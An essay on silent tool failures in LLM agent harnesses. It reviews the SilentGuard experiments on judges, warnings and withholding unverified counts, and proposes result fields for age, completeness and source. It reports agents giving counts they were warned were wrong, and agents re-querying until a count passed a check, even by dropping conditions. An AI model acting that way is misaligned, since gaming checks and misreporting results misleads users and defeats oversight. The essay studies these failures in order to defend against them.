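Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, test a harness that infers the likely cause of a failure and picks a matching remedy, such as a retry after a timeout or a fresh search for stale data. It makes a fixed number of attempts at most and verifies the outcome. On 100 tasks with injected faults, it succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, against 94.5 percent for a harness that only retried. In a separate test with plausible wrong outputs, no wrong answer got past the verifier, while versions without verification returned some.

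That zero is a share of completed outputs in a controlled setting. The people who plant errors in such a test know what a correct output looks like, and a verifier can benefit from that knowledge if its checks match the planted errors. Nothing in the shop's harness specifies that there should be 200 refunds. The result shows that verification can stop silent faults when the verifier has enough information to recognise them, but that information is hard to provide when a wrong total is plausible.

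### One judge in four settings

A reviewer can fail because it has no evidence that a result is wrong, or because the agent ignores its verdict. The SilentGuard paper tested these causes separately by running the same judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, in four settings. In two settings the judge saw only the task, the request and the reply. In the other two it also saw the results of the harness's own consistency queries, which test whether counts add up as they should. In one setting of each pair, the harness passed the judge's verdict to the agent as advice, and in the other it withheld results the judge rejected. The table shows the share of wrong answers in faulty runs.

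| | The judge advises the agent | The harness blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the consistency queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking without evidence had almost no effect, because a well-formed, plausible total gives a judge little reason to reject it. The Outcome Monitors of Panthi and Abdelfattah, which compare each result with patterns learned from earlier correct ones, had the same problem. They flagged 3.5 percent of faulty runs and 6.2 percent of fault-free ones. With blocking, 70.9 percent of counts were still wrong.

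Giving agents evidence of a fault without blocking them also achieved almost nothing. With the consistency queries, the judge flagged most faulty runs, but in 77.4 percent of the runs it flagged, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Warned agents did state less confidence, 0.43 compared with 1.00 on fault-free runs, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The shop owner might read "240 paid refunds, although this figure failed a consistency check", which is better than no caveat but still gives a wrong number.

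### Leave to abstain

The researchers then removed the judge and had the harness attach a warning whenever the consistency check failed. Agents still gave wrong counts in 70.1 percent of faulty runs, close to the 74.0 percent without any protection. When the instructions also let agents answer that the count could not be determined, the figure fell to 18.2 percent. With that permission but no warning, it was 73.3 percent, so the large drop required both the warning and the permission.

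The wording of the tasks may partly explain this. Each one ended by asking the agent to return "count=" followed by a number, which leaves no obvious place to express doubt. The researchers suggest a more general cause, citing work that argues training and scoring reward models for guessing. Either explanation could apply to the shop, whose owner asks for a total without saying what to do if there isn't one.

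Permission worked very unevenly. Among the seven open-weight models, the share of wrong counts after a warning with permission ranged from 0 to 59 percent. The OpenAI models differed almost as much:

| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and leave to abstain | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open-weight models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
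| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol had the highest rate of wrong counts without protection and responded best to a warning. Luna did slightly worse with a warning than without one. A developer who tested warnings only on Sol would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other two models in its family.

Warnings also lowered the OpenAI models' accuracy on fault-free tasks, from 92.1 percent to 71.8 percent with warnings alone and to 78.7 percent with permission added. Accuracy on these tasks was 98.1 percent when the harness withheld failed values.

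### How the harness withholds a value

SilentGuard, the system that produced the last column, follows a fixed procedure for a count:

1. The harness runs its extra queries and checks that the counts add up.
2. If they don't, it sends the original call again and releases the new count only if that one passes.
3. If the second count also fails, it removes the number from the reply. It tells the agent not to guess, but to query in a different way or answer that the count cannot be determined.
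4. If the agent then answers with a count that never passed a check, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it replies on the agent's behalf that the count cannot be determined.

Suppose the shop's server ignores the payment status and returns 240 as the count of "paid" refunds. The agent would never see the 240, so it would not report $6,000 to the owner. If the agent couldn't get a count that passed the check, the owner would learn that the figure was unavailable.

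Hiding the failed count from the agent matters, as well as checking its answer. In another version, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible. The open-weight models then gave wrong counts in 8.8 percent of faulty runs (range 0.5 to 24.8 percent), and the OpenAI models in 33.9 percent. In about half of the open-weight models' wrong answers, the agent had kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that count. An agent might pass the check by dropping the condition the server can't handle, for instance, which gives a correct count of something the owner hadn't asked about. SilentGuard tries to prevent this by rejecting a count from a query with fewer conditions than another query in the same run.

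### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving none. In faulty runs, agents said that the count could not be determined 95.8 percent of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. (Unprotected agents were sometimes right because a fault doesn't change every count.)

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common faults are. The researchers combined their faulty and fault-free results to estimate the outcome if a quarter of tasks met a fault. Out of 100 tasks, unprotected agents would give about 68 correct and 22 wrong answers. With SilentGuard, they would give about 64 correct and 2 wrong answers, and decline to answer the rest. Losing 4 correct answers to avoid 20 wrong ones is a good trade, as long as the faults are of a kind the check can detect.

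The check could detect all six fault types behind these figures. On six types the researchers wrote later, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. On tasks that asked for a list of records instead of a count, SilentGuard cut wrong lists from 37.8 to 11.5 percent on new faults, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7 to 7.1 percent.

The researchers also built a harness that tried to repair a failed count by recomputing it another way, and released the new count if that method passed its own check. On the original faults, this version was far more useful, with 57.3 percent of answers correct and 3.0 percent wrong. The true count could therefore often be recovered, though SilentGuard's agents rarely did so. But on the new faults, the repairing harness returned 102 wrong counts and 79 correct ones, and it marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. A wrong number marked as verified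 is worse than an ordinary wrong number, because a careful reader has less reason to check it.

The results on real public APIs look better. When the documentation gave one wrong filter name, SilentGuard cut wrong counts from 89.8 to 21.3 percent and raised correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. Nearly all of this improvement came from a simple check that compares each request with the API's published list of parameters. The check alone did as well, with 21.0 percent wrong and 70.8 percent correct. When the agent used the wrong name, the harness stopped the request before the server could ignore the filter and returned an error with the allowed parameters, so the agent could correct itself.

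The parameter check works only when the filter is a parameter. On the four services where the correct filter belongs inside a search string, between 29 and 57 percent of answers stayed wrong, compared with 6 percent or less on the other five. In the iNaturalist test with the wrong date format, the parameter check alone left every answer wrong. SilentGuard's other checks cut wrong answers to 20.0 percent, but only 2.9 percent of answers were correct, compared with the researchers' prediction of at least 50 percent.

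### How far to trust the trial

The researchers wrote down 39 predictions before their planned experiments, and 26 held. They reported the failures, including four about the simple method of sending every call twice. On ToolMaze, where half of the silent faults clear after one call, this method succeeded in 43.7 percent of runs with silent faults, compared with 36.0 percent for SilentGuard. It did not help with faults that lasted.

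The evidence on the strongest models is harder to check. The researchers ran the main test of the OpenAI models on an internal platform at Genentech, and company policy bars them from releasing the logs. They published only the answer counts, so outsiders can't recount the answers or find out why warnings made these models worse on fault-free tasks. Some comparison runs for one open-weight model have the same limitation. The researchers also ran the OpenAI models after the planned experiments, without writing down predictions first. They designed SilentGuard as well as the main test and its faults, so the 1.7 percent is best read as what withholding can do when the check suits the fault.

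### Who should decide

There is a good case for leaving the decision to the model, because it has the user's request and a wrong number can still be useful for answering it. Suppose the owner asks only whether March refunds exceeded $10,000. With the count of 240 and the information that the server ignored the payment status, an agent can safely answer no, because even 240 refunds come to only $6,000. It could not give this answer if the harness hid the count.

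Checks can also be wrong. ToolMaze's tools allow no exact check, so SilentGuard relied on rules learned from earlier correct results, which sometimes reject good data. When the harness withheld results based on these rules, agents completed 32.1 percent of tasks, against 33.5 percent when it only warned them. This small difference doesn't support blocking results on weak evidence. Training may also help models respond better. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse when the harness's check failed, and its wrong answers on faults it hadn't seen in training fell from 73.3 to 6.7 percent. The model still depended on the check, and it accepted every count from a server whose false answers agreed with one another.

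The case for taking the decision away from agents is that they saw well-founded warnings, often repeated them, and reported the number anyway. How often they did so varied so much between models that a shop relying on warnings would have to retest its agent whenever it changed models. With SilentGuard, no model gave a wrong count in more than 4 percent of faulty runs. A failed exact check also leaves the model little to judge, since it shows that the server has mishandled at least one of the queries. Blocking would deny an answer to the owner who asked about $10,000, but most owners who ask for a total want the total.

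The two cases are compatible because they concern different decisions. An exact check is better than the model at deciding whether an unverified number may appear in the answer, while the model is better at deciding what to try next, such as another query, another tool or a question to the owner. The tests on public APIs came closest to this division of work. The harness refused the faulty request and listed the allowed parameters, and the agent rewrote the query. Agents with SilentGuard also recovered the right answer most often in these tests.

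## Tool results that state their age, completeness and source

SilentGuard needs four extra queries to fully check the number of paid March refunds, because the tool's reply contains only a number. If the reply also listed the filters the server applied, the harness could detect an ignored filter by comparing that list with the request. A few more fields would expose most of the other faults in the refund list.

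### The refund list, field by field

Suppose the agent calls `list_refunds` on 1 April to get March refunds marked "paid", and the server still sends at most 100 records per reply. The original reply is a list of 100 records, each with a date and `amount: 25`. The table shows what a programmer could add to this reply, using invented field names.

| Field | Before | After | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
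| `data_as_of` | Missing | 1 April, 09:00 | A copy made on 28 March |
| `fetched_at` | Missing | 1 April, 09:00 | An old reading that the agent is reusing |
| `total_matching` | Missing | 200 | Missing records, when compared with `returned` |
| `returned` | Missing | 100 | Missing records, when compared with `total_matching` |
| `next_page` | Missing | A code that fetches the next 100 | A list that continues |
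| `filters_applied` | Missing | Month: March; status: paid | An ignored filter |
| `left_out` | Missing | Nothing | Archived refunds, or a shard that did not respond |
| `amount` | 25 | Renamed `refund_usd`: 25 | Cents, euros or order prices |
| `source` | Missing | Refund database, live | A cached copy or a summary |

`fetched_at` records when the data was fetched, and `data_as_of` records when it was current. If a cache returns the 28 March copy on 1 April, `fetched_at` is 1 April but `data_as_of` is 28 March. If the agent reuses a list it fetched on 28 March, both fields are 28 March. A program can catch both problems by checking that `data_as_of` falls after the end of the requested month.

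A count can reveal only losses that happen after the server counts. Suppose the tool searches an index that holds 170 of the 200 paid refunds. The server counts 170 matches and returns 170 records, so the numbers agree even though 30 refunds are missing. Likewise, a date can show only how much time has passed since a program wrote it. If the server stamps the reply with the time of the query instead of the date of the index, old data looks new. Each field should therefore come from the software closest to the original records.

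The source matters most once a result leaves the context. If the agent saves "March refunds: $2,500" in its notes, it cannot tell in a later session how complete the figure was. Saving "March refunds: $2,500, from 100 of 200 records" would preserve that information. *When Errors Become Narratives* attributes some of its system's invented reports to summaries from earlier days that entered the context with no mark of their origin. One of the system's defences is to label information by how trustworthy its source is.

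### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what is new, including a required `resultType` on every result and a required freshness field on some. The standard covers only part of what the refund list needs:

| Information | In the result of a tool call | Elsewhere in the standard |
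|---|---|---|
| Whether the call worked | Required `resultType`; `isError` for failures | Numbered error codes |
| Date of the data | Optional `lastModified` on a block of content | Optional `lastModified` on resources |
| How long a copy stays fresh | No standard field | Required `ttlMs` on lists and resource reads |
| Whether more records follow | No standard field | Optional `nextCursor` on four kinds of list |
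| Total number of records | No standard field | No standard field |
| Filters applied | No standard field | No standard field |
| Unit | No standard field | No standard field |
| Origin | The server's name, recommended | The server's name, recommended |

A resource here is a file or other data that a server publishes for reading, as opposed to a tool that the model calls.

A programmer can already add the missing information. The shop's output schema could require `total_matching` and `data_as_of`, and a harness that validates results would then reject a reply without them. But another tool's programmer might call the total `count`, so no single piece of code could check every tool.

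The 2026 revision also makes it easier to leave this information out, because it lets a structured result be any JSON value, including a bare list, which has no place for a date or a total. The example in the Model Context Protocol's text on tools is a `list_users` tool that returns two users as a bare list. Units can get lost too. In the weather example, the result contains the number 22.5, but "celsius" appears only in the schema's description of the field, so the model learns the unit only if the harness passes that description on.

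### Freshness and missing pages

McCaffrey (2026) proposed `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a program may treat a result as fresh, to help programs reuse results. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires it for lists of tools, prompts and resources and for resource reads, but not for tool calls. The refund list would have the field only if the shop published the list as a resource. The rule would then be that a copy is fresh while

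now < time of receipt + ttlMs.

The `ttlMs` period starts when the program receives the copy, whereas the HTTP caching rule also counts the time since the original server produced or last confirmed it. If the server sends the 28 March list on 1 April with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes), the receiving program treats a four-day-old list as fresh for five minutes.

The standard describes the value as a hint, and the server may change the data before the time runs out. A server can also comply without giving any useful information. The default in the PHP toolkit is 0, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching*. This means a program should not rely on its copy later, but it doesn't show how old the data was on arrival. The TypeScript toolkit limits the time to 24 hours, even if the server sets a longer one, according to Model Context Protocol's page on that toolkit.

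The optional `lastModified` date is closer to what the shop needs but ambiguous. A value of 28 March could mean that the list is an old copy, or that nobody has changed the refunds since.

For long lists, Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) has the server add a `nextCursor` code when more results exist. The receiving program should treat a missing code as the end of the list, so if the server omits it by mistake, the program will take a partial list as complete. The program also must not assume a fixed page size, so it cannot infer from receiving exactly 100 records that there are more. An empty string is a valid code, but a common test in Python and JavaScript treats it as missing, so a program using that test would stop too early.

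The receiving program can also ignore the code. In *MCP*, a thread on the support forum of the coding editor Cursor, a user described a server that offered 14 tools on two pages. Cursor requested only the first page and registered eight tools. A reply confirmed the fault and attributed it to Cursor's own software. Following the standard can also shorten the list. On web connections, the receiving program must drop any tool whose definition breaks certain formatting rules, and should log a warning, which the model probably never sees.

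### Empty results

Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) requires a server to return an error, not an empty list, when a resource does not exist, because the reader could not otherwise tell a missing resource from an empty one. Tool calls have no matching rule, although an empty refund list can be at least as ambiguous.

Anthropic's interface accepts even less information, because the content of a tool result is optional. Anthropic's guide to handling tool calls gives an example result that contains only the call's identifier. That is convenient for a tool that has nothing to return, but a search tool should provide more information.

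*Responses API file_search intermittently returns zero results for the same prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a search tool that sometimes found the right files and sometimes returned nothing, with no error. If this one user's report is accurate, including the number of files searched in the result would help, because an agent should respond differently to "0 matches in 12 files" than to "0 matches in 0 files".

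### What web services and tool-writing guides add

Web services already supply some of this information, such as the total number of matches. HTTP responses can also include an `Age` field, which gives the age of a cached reply, and a `Link` field, which can point to the next page. The model sees these fields only if the tool's code copies them into the result.

Company guides for tool builders concentrate on keeping results short. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends paginating, filtering or truncating any result that could be long. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). When a tool truncates a result, the guide recommends adding instructions for the agent on how to proceed, for example with several narrow searches. The guide gives no advice on empty results, dates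 or units.

*Tool Output Design*, part of a course by the web-hosting company Vercel, gives more specific advice about counts. It teaches programmers to cap a text search at 50 matches, return the total and tell the model when matches have been left out, so that the model can ask for more. IBM's guidance for agent builders deals with requests instead. It warns of operations that succeed technically but do the wrong thing, and recommends rejecting invalid inputs with a structured error message.

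### Refusing a request or ignoring part of it

Servers that ignore unknown parameters let old programs keep working after an update and don't reject a request over a harmless extra, such as a tracking label. Refusing such a request requires at least one more call and can break a program that nobody maintains. But a filter determines which records belong in the answer, so ignoring one can return the wrong records. In the audit of public APIs, the servers that refused a wrong filter name gave the agent a chance to correct it.

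The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, but validation catches an unknown parameter only if the schema forbids it. For a tool without parameters, a schema that specifies only the type "object" accepts any parameters, and the recommended version adds a line that forbids them. Other tools need the same line. If `status` were an optional filter and the agent wrote `payment_status`, the request would pass validation without that line. With it, the agent would get an error and could try again.

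The standard's example of a helpful error is for a flight with a departure date in the past. The message explains that the date must be in the future and gives the current date, which the model probably lacked. The equivalent for the shop would be "Unknown filter `payment_status`. Available filters: `month`, `status`."

A server that must accept unknown parameters could list in its reply the ones it ignored. The harness could then treat an ignored filter as an error but let an ignored label pass.

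### An error or a marked partial result

Suppose the tool can fetch only 100 of the 200 refunds. It could return an error and no records, or the 100 records with a mark. The better choice depends on the owner's question:

- "Has order 1017 been refunded?" If the order is among the 100, the partial list is enough.
- "Did March refunds exceed $2,000?" The 100 records already come to $2,500, so the answer is yes.
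- "How much did we refund in March?" The partial list cannot answer this, and an agent that overlooks the mark will report $2,500.

Returning an error would prevent the owner from getting the wrong total, but it would also rule out two answers that the partial list supports. In RetryRealistic, agents fabricated less after a refusal than after partial data, but those agents had another way to get the answer.

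The harness can often avoid the choice by fetching every page before the model sees anything. For the shop, that takes one extra call. For the historical archive that returned 20 of its 4,772 documents from 1920, it would take 239 calls in all. A harness therefore needs to limit automatic fetching and mark any results cut off by that limit as incomplete.

The standard has no middle setting between success and error. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets extensions add values for `resultType`, so an extension could define "partial" for all tools. A program that doesn't know the extension would still need some way to handle the new value.

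### A typed field or a sentence

A typed field has a fixed name and data type, such as `total_matching: 200`. A program can compare `total_matching` with `returned` and fetch the next page without calling the model. A sentence such as "This list is incomplete" is easier to add, but usually only the model can act on it.

In tests by Li and colleagues, rules in a request schema stopped mistakes far more reliably than rules written as sentences. Typed fields in results may help in a similar way, but only if the harness has code that reads them. Otherwise the model reads a field such as `total_matching` as text, which may be less clear than a sentence.

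The Model Context Protocol recommends repeating a structured result as text so that older programs can read it. This roughly doubles the result's length if the harness passes both copies to the model. A programmer could instead write only the counts twice, as fields for the harness and as a short sentence for the model, and include the records once.

The sentence belongs at the start, where a harness that cuts off the end of a long result won't remove it.

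### The cost in context

Suppose each refund record takes 30 tokens, and the fields for age, completeness and source add 90 tokens to each result. A result with 100 records grows from 3,000 tokens to 3,090, or 3 percent. A lookup of one refund grows from 30 to 120, four times as long. The agent processes the extra text again at every step until the harness shortens its history.

Fields that describe the whole list add few tokens because they appear once. A 10-token source label on every record would add 1,000 tokens to the list of 100 refunds, a third of the list's length. Labeling each record is worthwhile only if the records come from different sources.

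Anthropic suggests giving tools a parameter that lets the agent choose a "concise" or "detailed" result. In its Slack example, the concise result takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206, partly because the concise one leaves out identifiers that later calls need. If the shop's tool offered this choice, both versions should include the counts and dates, since an agent that doesn't suspect a fault would have no reason to ask for them.

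The shortest result would be a total that the server calculates, such as "200 refunds, $5,000". This removes the page limit as a source of error, but it also hides the records. If the server ignored the status filter, the agent could no longer see that 40 of the refunds were unpaid. Stating which filters were applied is therefore more important for a total than for a full list of records.

### The same data with and without a marker

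No published experiment seems to have added this whole set of fields to a tool's ordinary results and compared the agents' answers. Several studies have tested one marker at a time:

| Marker | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true total and a note that the list is incomplete (Jeffries) | Answers that presented the partial list as complete | 62% | 0% |
| The date and time on every message (Cheng and colleagues) | Best score for choosing when to call a tool again, where guessing gives 50 | Just over 55 | No higher than 65 |
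| A notice that a file has changed (Liu and colleagues) | Correct answers by Claude Sonnet 5, out of 40 | 20 | 26 |
| A warning that a count failed a consistency check (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*) | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 70.1% |

The marker with the largest effect specified what was missing, but that test measured only whether models described the list honestly, not whether they would fetch the rest.

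The consistency warning had the smallest effect, and it didn't give the agents a better number. With a `next_page` code, the shop's agent could fetch the rest of the list, so the code might work better than a general warning, but this is untested. A test could give agents the same 100 refunds with and without the counts and the code, include months with exactly 100 refunds, and record whether the agents make a second call and what total they report.

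### When agents ignore the fields or the fields are wrong

The main objection to these fields is that an agent can read a warning and ignore it. In one part of the SilentGuard experiments, agents still reported the flagged count in 64.4 percent of the runs where they received a warning. The objection is weaker for typed fields that the harness checks, because the harness can fetch the next page or block an unfiltered list before the model starts to calculate.

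The objection is harder to answer when a faulty tool also gives wrong information about its own results. A server might fill in `filters_applied` by copying the request, so the field would read "status: paid" above a list of all 240 refunds. A tool might count the records it received and present that number as the total, as the archive's search did. An attacker could make all the fields agree. Having separate code produce each field gives some protection. If the database counts the matches and another program splits the results into pages, a fault in the splitting doesn't affect the count.

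In the Model Context Protocol, tools can carry annotations about their own behaviour, such as whether they make destructive changes. Under a compromise described in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, all annotations are hints, and the receiving program must distrust them by default and decide how much weight each deserves. A tool's report that its results are complete deserves no more trust than these annotations.

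An imperfect completeness field can still be useful, provided that it doesn't replace a better check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lists are cut short, and an agent that compares every list with the bank's record finds 80 of them and misses 20. If the agent relies instead on a completeness field that reveals 90 of the cuts, it misses only 10. If the field reveals only 50, the agent misses 50, which is worse than checking the bank's record. An agent that uses both this weaker field and the bank's record would miss about 10, if the two fail independently.

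A programmer can find out how reliable a field is by breaking the tool on purpose. Without such a test, a check that does nothing looks the same as one that finds nothing wrong, which is why 67 checks in the system described in *When Errors Become Narratives* ran on empty text for months without anyone noticing. For the shop, the programmer could lower the page limit to 50 and confirm that `total_matching` stays at 200, then disable the status filter and confirm that "paid" disappears from `filters_applied`.
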